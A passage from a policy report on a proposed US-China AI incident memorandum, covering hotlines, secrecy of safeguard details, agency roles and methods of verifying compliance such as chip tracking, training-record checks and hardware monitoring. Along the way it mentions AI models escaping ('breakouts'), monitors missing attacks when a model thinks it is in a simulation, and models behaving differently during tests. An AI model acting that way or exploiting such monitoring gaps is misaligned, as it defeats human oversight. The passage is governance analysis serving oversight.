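The main doubt about a hotline is whether anyone would answer it. Washington and Beijing have had a presidential phone link since 1998 and agreed on a defence line in 2008, according to War on the Rocks. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Founders Pledge's *Call me, maybe?* finds little empirical evidence that hotlines in general work.

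Elmgren and Koh propose that civilian agencies run the line, use it regularly and keep arguments over blame off it. The memorandum could add that a warning is not an admission of fault, so that governments have less reason to delay. These measures would help with ordinary incidents but might fail in a serious political crisis, when Beijing has sometimes refused contact to show displeasure. Even so, the line costs so little that it is worth having.

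Speed also depends on how quickly developers report a breakout to their own government. Elmgren and Koh accept that both countries' domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped, but argue that the governments should build the channel now because better systems might take too long to develop.

### What stays secret

A full account of safeguards could help an attacker. It is fairly harmless to tell a rival that monitors read a model's reasoning, but disclosing that the monitors miss attacks when the model believes it is in a simulation gives the rival a weakness to exploit. Even a test's pass mark can be sensitive. The Asia Society explains that the American cyber benchmark is classified partly because its thresholds might reveal what the government knows about hacking.

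If direct technical exchanges prove too risky, Sheehan suggests that officials discuss their broad approaches to testing. The governments could separate information about these approaches from technical details.

| Subject | What each side could share | What it would keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons tests | The kinds of help that testers look for | Test questions and dangerous answers |
| Cyber tests | Who runs them and at what stage | Pass marks and unrepaired software flaws |
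| Monitoring | Which training runs and tests it covers | Detection rules and known ways round them |
| Stopping a model | Who can order it, and the time limit | Network plans and access codes |
| Past breakouts | The cause and the repair, once finished | Victims' data |

The last row follows what companies already do. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of failures in their monitoring and the changes they made. A developer loses much less by describing a weakness after repairing it, and others can check whether they have the same one. While a breakout is still in progress, however, the other country may need details before the repair is ready. An urgent warning should give the addresses and software involved, but it need not explain how the model escaped.

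Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it, according to the Asia Society. Their objection to summaries is reasonable, but officials in Washington can easily read requests for access as attempts to obtain American technology. A memorandum cannot satisfy both sides on this. Summaries would let the governments learn from each other's methods, but neither could certify that the other's models were safe.

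General research on controlling models is more suitable for publication. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might gain from publishing it even if China kept its own research secret, because Chinese developers could use it to make their open models safer, and Americans use some of those models. But publication would also show attackers which methods to study.

### How the parties handle disputes and updates

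In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other at sea, and some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required crews to keep clear of the other side's ships and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at them. The navies exchanged information about collisions through their naval attachés and met every year to review the agreement. It renewed automatically every three years unless one side withdrew. It did not limit the size of either fleet, which made it easier to accept.

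This is a good model for settling disputes over AI incidents, because the people who understood the ships discussed what had gone wrong. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a similar dialogue based on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the United States and China signed in 1998. The two countries would use it to develop shared definitions, exchange routine information, set procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards.

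A dispute clause could let either government ask about a suspected breakout and expect a written answer within 14 days. Technical officials would review the facts, then refer any remaining disagreement to the leaders of the dialogue. The memorandum would impose no penalty, but a government that received an evasive answer could make its complaint public or stop sharing information.

The memorandum needs a faster procedure for updates than for disputes. The governments could put thresholds and contact details in an annex and review it every six months. The EU similarly lets the Commission adjust its compute threshold without a new law. The memorandum itself could expire after two years unless the governments renewed it. A short term would also give both sides a regular chance to withdraw quietly, which is a disadvantage if relations are bad when it ends.

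The R Street Institute opposes signing any agreement, because a country that honours it accepts limits while one that cheats undetected gains an advantage. That argument is strong against a cap on training but much weaker against these clauses, under which an honest country would give up some information but could keep training its models. The agreement is more likely to fail because one side stops attending talks over an unrelated quarrel. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks, as Kimmel recalls. The maritime agreement also did not prevent the 2001 collision.

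### Who would run it

The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that the people who understand frontier models are not the ones with the power to act. Xiao uses the same phrase. CAISI has more experience testing these models than any other American agency, but it cannot order companies to do anything. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. The NSA has expertise and influence, but as an intelligence agency it is an awkward choice for exchanging information with China.

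China's problem is different. The CAC has authority over public AI services, while much of the expertise on frontier risks is in universities and research institutes. Several of these belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that is sometimes presented as CAISI's counterpart. Some of its members test models, but the association itself does not. The foreign ministry can speak for China abroad, but it lacks the necessary technical staff and does not have the rank to direct other ministries.

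The 2024 Geneva talks are often cited as a warning about this mismatch, though accounts of them differ. Brookings and McGuire say that the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats. The Asia Society thinks both sides relied too much on generalists. On either account, the delegates could not turn a discussion of testing into a continuing programme.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that each country pair a diplomatic office with a technical one. The United States would use the State Department and CAISI, and China would use the foreign ministry and the CAC. They also suggest an AI version of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, the State Department office that handles messages under the 1988 launch agreement. A State Department official would run the new center, with a deputy from CAISI. They consider the CAC a possible lead agency in China because it has both technical staff and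 access to senior leaders.

Sheehan points out in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that Washington cannot choose its preferred Chinese partner. Each government would therefore have to name its own pair of agencies in the annex. The Treasury and He Lifeng's office could continue to supervise the talks. Duty officers in the named agencies could send urgent warnings without first seeking approval from trade negotiators, and technical staff could handle the routine exchange of methods.

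The memorandum would also need to give companies a role, since they hold most of the information. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, said that the private sector was missing from the planned alert system (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Godek and Elmgren would include industry representatives in their technical groups. In an emergency, the duty officer would also need the phone number of an engineer who could stop the model, which is a good reason to include an emergency contact in every registration notice.

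## How compliance could be checked, and why it is hard

Some checks on a US-China agreement are possible today. Satellites can find large data centres, inspectors can visit them, and intelligence agencies can look for signs of cheating. But nobody has built and tested a system that would let one government see what the other country's AI chips are computing without exposing the secrets of that country's companies. This matters most for the promise to register every covered model, because it is much harder to prove that no unregistered model exists than to confirm facts about a registered one.

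| Promise | What an inspector could observe | What a country could hide | Methods that help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every covered model is registered | Data centres, chip sales, power use, training records | A secret site, or a secret training run at a known site | Chip tracking, partial re-computation, hardware monitoring, intelligence |
| Declared safeguards are in place | Test results, the model's answers, staff procedures | Weaker safeguards on internal versions, or a different model from the one tested | Tests on jointly secured computers, interviews, whistleblowers |
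| Breakouts are reported | Incident logs, network records, damage to victims | A breakout that no outsider noticed | Victims' reports, network records, whistleblowers |

### Counting chips and finding data centres

A finished model fits on a few storage drives, so inspectors have little hope of finding an unregistered one by searching for it. It is easier to look for the computing power that trained it. Take a training run at the memorandum's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. To finish in 100 days, or 8,640,000 seconds, it would need

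10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000 chips

Nvidia's H100 chip works at about this speed when it reaches 40% of its theoretical maximum. A site with 29,000 of them would draw about 29 megawatts.

New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory, follow it to its buyer and later check a random sample of chips at their declared addresses. Chinese factories make far fewer AI chips, but they would need the same supervision.

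Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A secret run of 10²⁶ operations would need only about 3% of that million. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large, visible facilities.

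Satellites can find many of the large sites, mainly by their cooling equipment. In one analysis of satellite images, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the owners may not have been trying to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state could conceivably conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the 29,000-chip run.

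Once a site is known, inspectors can visit it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes some cheaper checks that already exist for export controls: remote video inspections, audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies sell, and comparisons between a buyer's declared use of its chips and its line of business. The last of these costs little and is not intrusive. The paper suggests that export enforcement could serve as a trial for wider AI agreements. However, counting the chips at a site does not show what they are computing.

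### Checking training records

The best-known answer to that problem comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a DeepMind language model. It works in six steps:

1. At random moments, each chip's built-in software copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It also records a hash, a short code calculated from the copy. Any change to the copy would produce a different hash.
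2. The developer keeps a transcript of the whole training run, with the data in order, the settings and regular copies of the full weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript that accounts for it.
5. Inspectors choose a few short segments of the transcript, repeat the training for those segments and compare the results with the weights the developer recorded. Small differences are normal, but a large one suggests a false transcript.
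6. If the transcript holds up, it shows how much computing power the run used and on what data. Inspectors can then look for the model in the register.

Repeating only a few segments of a training run avoids most of the computation needed to repeat all of it. To protect the developer's secrets, this would be done on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides have secured and disconnected from the internet. The developer would load its data and weights onto the cluster, and only the result of the check would leave it.

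Inspectors need only a small sample because a single incriminating chip is enough. Suppose that a country has one million chips, and 29,000 of them spend 100 days training an unregistered model that is already past the threshold. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, and each inspection covers the previous 30 days, about 95% of the chips in the run will hold one. A randomly chosen chip then has a chance of 0.029 × 0.95, or about 2.8%, of exposing the run. For a 90% chance of catching it, inspectors must check

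ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.028) ≈ 83 chips

over the course of the run. A snapshot from before the model reached the threshold would prove nothing, so Shavit promises reliable detection only for runs of at least twice the limit.

The number of inspectors needed would also be manageable. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world within a month of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit assumed ten million chips. Using Epoch AI's chip count instead would roughly double the number of inspectors, but catching runs of 10²⁶ operations would take only a tenth as many.

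The technical problems are harder. Most existing chips do not keep such records, and some cannot be altered to do so. Chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit had no reliable way for a chip to distinguish these from AI training. Above all, a government might forge a transcript. Researchers have defeated simpler versions of the test, and a state could afford to spend more on the forgery than on the original run. Shavit's partial solution is to make developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, and to let inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

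### Monitoring hardware and networks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compare the main alternatives in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They divide the problem into four questions: whether the developer described its computing work truthfully, whether that work obeys the rules, whether the known data centres did any other large jobs, and whether there are hidden data centres. A cheat will exploit whichever check is least likely to catch it, so perfect inspections of known sites achieve little if a hidden site would go undetected.

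One way to answer the first three questions is to have chips sign certificates stating which code and data produced a model. The chips' security features would prevent their owner from altering the certificates. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of these features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of them to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand a government's hackers. China would also have to trust chips designed in the United States, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's.

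Separate devices avoid some of this difficulty because both governments can examine their design. Network taps would record a sample of the data that passes between chips, and inspectors would compare it with what the declared work should produce. Power meters and other sensors would show whether the declared work accounts for the chips' activity. An undeclared job might make the declared ones look slower than expected, or make the chips use more electricity than the declared work should need. But these measurements are imprecise. If 29,000 out of a million chips are doing undeclared work, a metering system with a 5% margin of error could easily miss them.

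*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a newer design that monitors only a data centre's connection to the outside world. A device hashes and timestamps all traffic entering or leaving, and the inspector can later ask the developer to show that its declared work matches this record. The device would be simpler to install than taps between thousands of chips. But a secret training run might need little outside traffic, especially if someone carried the data in and the finished model out on a drive, so inspectors would still need cameras and physical searches.

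### Confirming safeguards

An open-weight model's refusals are the easiest safeguard to check, because anyone can download the model and test it. The US could test many Chinese models this way without China's help, but China can usually test American models only through their public services. Neither government would learn much from such tests about the versions that developers use internally.

For those, Baker and colleagues suggest running tests on a trusted cluster. The developer would supply the model and the inspectors the questions, and each side would see only the agreed results. This would also reduce the risk, discussed in the previous section, that describing a safeguard helps someone defeat it.

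Inspectors must then confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. They could pick answers at random from the developer's records, rerun the questions that produced them on the declared model, and compare the results. A mismatch might show that the developer had used another model or removed a filter. A model often gives different answers to the same question, so the developer would also need to record the settings that produced each answer. Models may also behave differently during tests, so passing a test is weak evidence that a safeguard works.

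Many of the safeguards in a breakout plan depend on people. No sensor on a chip can confirm that OpenAI's staff would pause a suspicious test within 30 minutes. Inspectors could interview several staff members separately, examine records of past alerts or ask for an unannounced drill. A drill would provide much better evidence than a written policy, but a company could still follow the safeguards during the drill and relax them afterwards.

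The most thorough audits would combine surprise visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who defined this level of assurance called it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

### Detecting unreported breakouts

Large training runs leave physical traces, but a breakout may use only a few chips for a few hours. Chip counts and power meters would be almost useless for detecting one. The best evidence may come from the victim, as it did in the Hugging Face case. Security companies and intelligence agencies could also trace an attack to a developer's servers.

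Network records might help to establish what happened. If an inspector held hashes of all the traffic that left a data centre, the developer could not later alter its own copy of that traffic without the hashes failing to match. Hashes do not reveal the contents, so the inspector would still need the developer to produce the original data. The records also would not cover an attack launched from an outside testing company's computers.

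The harder problem is deciding whether a missing report is a violation. One of Anthropic's breakouts went unnoticed for about seven months, so the company could not have reported it during that time. A foreign government that found it first might reasonably have suspected a cover-up. An agreement that punishes late reports without requiring monitoring would also give developers a reason not to look for incidents.

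Checking whether developers monitor their tests would be more practical. Inspectors could ask which tests the monitors cover, compare the list with a random sample of computing records, and see whether staff investigated the alerts. This would not prove that developers had reported every breakout, but it would make it harder for them to claim credibly that they didn't know about one.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

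People can provide evidence on all three promises. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, including whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The other three are chip features, network taps and sensors. Each layer could in principle be enough to check compliance on its own, so an agreement that used several would have some protection if one failed.

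A whistleblower programme would let employees see some of what their employer had told the inspectors, so they could recognise a lie. It would also give them regular private meetings with inspectors, rewards for useful reports and protection from punishment. Each government would probably have to make it legal for its citizens to report violations to foreign inspectors, which neither country's security services would welcome. Inspectors would have to keep their questions narrow enough to avoid exposing trade secrets.

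Large projects are hard to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for its early Gemini models. Those lists probably left out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. But a government planning to cheat could choose a small group, vet its members carefully and watch them. AI is also taking over more of the research, so future projects may have fewer potential witnesses.

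Intelligence agencies can monitor compliance without the other side's permission, and even the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But a government may be unable to show its evidence without exposing the source. Accusations based on secret evidence are easy for the other side to deny, and third countries may not believe them.

### Readiness and cost

The methods that depend on people are closest to use, while the technical ones could eventually give stronger assurance.

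| Layer | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Skilled attackers may defeat them | Early versions exist, but are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Still in research |
| Power meters and other sensors | Imprecise, and may need one device per chip | Still in research |
| Whistleblowers | A small, loyal group may keep the secret | Ready to set up |
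| Staff interviews | People may lie convincingly | Long used in other fields |
| National intelligence | Hard to share the evidence | Already in use |

Replacing insecure chips could be extremely expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding external devices would be cheaper, but precise monitoring might require millions of them. Using one sensor per server rack would require fewer devices but produce larger errors.

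Developing the technology would cost far less than installing it. IFP, the think tank whose researchers wrote the Noahpinion recommendations, estimates that a good cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. It wants the government's testing centre and the industry to build such clusters, offer prizes and then let teams try to cheat on mock agreements. Letting teams try to cheat seems especially useful, because a method that works among honest companies may fail against a government.

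IFP reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. It considers none of the technologies mature and thinks a reliable international agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* gave a more hopeful assessment in 2025, that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made". The two views are compatible, because a field of 50 people is too small to count as a serious effort.

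IFP also suggests letting a trusted AI system inspect the secret data, report only whether the developer had complied, and then have its memory wiped. This could protect secrets better than using a human inspector, who would remember what they saw. But the US and China would first have to agree on an AI system they both trusted.

### Why a fixed threshold becomes easier to evade

Better training methods make compliance harder to check each year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continues, developers would need far fewer chips in a few years to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today.

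| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for 100 days | How visible the site would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 29,000 | Satellites would probably find it unless someone hid it |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | Near the limit in the satellite analysis |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | Hard to distinguish |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | Cooling much like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 120 | Little bigger than a 12-metre container |

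After one year, an equally capable model would fall well below a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its developer would not have to register it on grounds of compute. The governments could lower the threshold by a factor of three each year to keep covering such models, but they would soon have to find sites that satellites cannot recognise. Random chip inspections would also get harder, because catching a run on 1,100 of a million chips would take about 2,200 checks instead of 83.

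The rate could slow down, or AI-led research could make it much faster. If the number of chips needed fell tenfold each year, it would drop from the original 29,000 to 290 in two years. A cheater could also use fewer chips for longer, or spread the training run over several small sites, although tracking chips from the factory would still help against that.

This problem is less serious for a register than it appears from the table. The most capable models of 2028 will probably still need enormous data centres, even if developers could by then train a 2026 model in a small building. The memorandum also covers models that fall below the threshold but that a government finds dangerous. Baker and colleagues similarly see verification as a way to oversee models near the frontier and gain time to build defences, since no agreement could keep any given capability rare forever.

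### The superintelligence draft as the demanding case

A treaty to prevent a capability altogether would need much stricter rules. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a hundredth of the memorandum's threshold, and about 290 H100s would reach it in 100 days. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10²³ operations.

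Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set thresholds, and this draft sets the lowest. It would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. At the speed used above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the prohibited level but only 18 days to reach the level that requires monitoring. The rule would therefore work much better against banned runs than against unapproved small ones.

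Governments would find existing chips through compulsory reporting, sales records, electricity use, intelligence and challenge inspections (visits to sites that another party suspects). At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips, because remote methods are not yet reliable. They would also check that approved runs used only techniques on an official list.

To stop the yearly fall shown in the table, the draft would restrict the research that causes it. Verification would include interviews with researchers, of whom there are thousands or tens of thousands, according to the draft. Restricting research follows from the aim of preventing superintelligence, but governments would have to police ideas as well as machines, and they might still miss a breakthrough made by a few people with ordinary computers.

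Koopmanschap and Barten think close supervision of known chips would be technically sufficient, since inspectors could shut a site down as a last resort. But they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. American officials who worry about sending Beijing a list of unreleased models would also object to Chinese inspectors beside the servers that hold those models, and Chinese officials would object to American inspectors for the same reason.

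The authors accept that the political will does not exist and propose that governments start with transparency and confidence-building measures, then add restrictions as support grows. A memorandum on registration could serve as an early stage, though many of its supporters would not want to reach the last one. War on the Rocks describes a less ambitious use of monitoring, in which both countries continue to develop AI but accept some checks on data centres so that each has warning of what the other is doing. That bargain is easier to keep because a gap in monitoring reduces the warning but does not leave an honest country held back by a legal limit that the other is breaking.

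### How likely detection has to be

The payoff model from the section on one-sided regulation gives a rough idea of how good verification must be. If both sides keep their safeguards, each gets −4. A side that secretly drops them gets −12 + *g*, where *g* is its advantage over the other. Suppose that when one side catches the other cheating, both drop their safeguards and get −20. If the chance of detection is *q*, a cheat can expect

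(1 − *q*)(*g* − 12) − 20*q*

This is worse than −4 when

*q* > (*g* − 8) ÷ (*g* + 8)

| Advantage from cheating (*g*) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 8 or less | None |
| 12 | 20% |
| 20 | 43% |
| 30 | 58% |
| 100 | 85% |

Registration and breakout plans have a low *g*, so in this model neither country would need much verification to accept them. Intelligence, interviews and occasional visits might well be enough. A compulsory wait between AI models has a much higher *g* and would need verification methods that nobody has yet shown to work. A government might still hide an AI model from the register for reasons not in the table, such as military secrecy.

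Several weak methods can add up to a strong one. If three methods each had a 30% chance of catching a cheat and failed independently, together they would have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³), which is enough even when *g* is 30. But they may not fail independently. A state that confined its secret to a small, closely watched group would make whistleblowers, interviews and human spies all less likely to expose it.

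The calculation also assumes that cheating is detected before the cheating side gains anything from it. If that side keeps half of its advantage after discovery, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 20% to 29% when *g* is 12, and from 58% to 96% when *g* is 30. In a close race, an inspection that finds a secret run a month after it ends may come too late to deter cheating.

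False alarms also make cheating harder to deter. If an honest country has a 10% chance of a false accusation that ends the agreement, the value of honesty falls from −4 to −5.6. When *g* is 12, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating then rises from 20% to 28%. More sensitive monitoring would catch more cheats, but might also produce more false alarms.

Finally, the model assumes that the victim responds. It has good reason to respond whenever *g* is above 8, but a real government may also want to protect trade deals and summits, and the evidence may be unclear. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause at the suspected site and partial penalties. The 2015 hacking pledge had no such steps. Without them, a government that saw one odd power reading would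 have to either ignore it or abandon the agreement, and it would probably ignore it.
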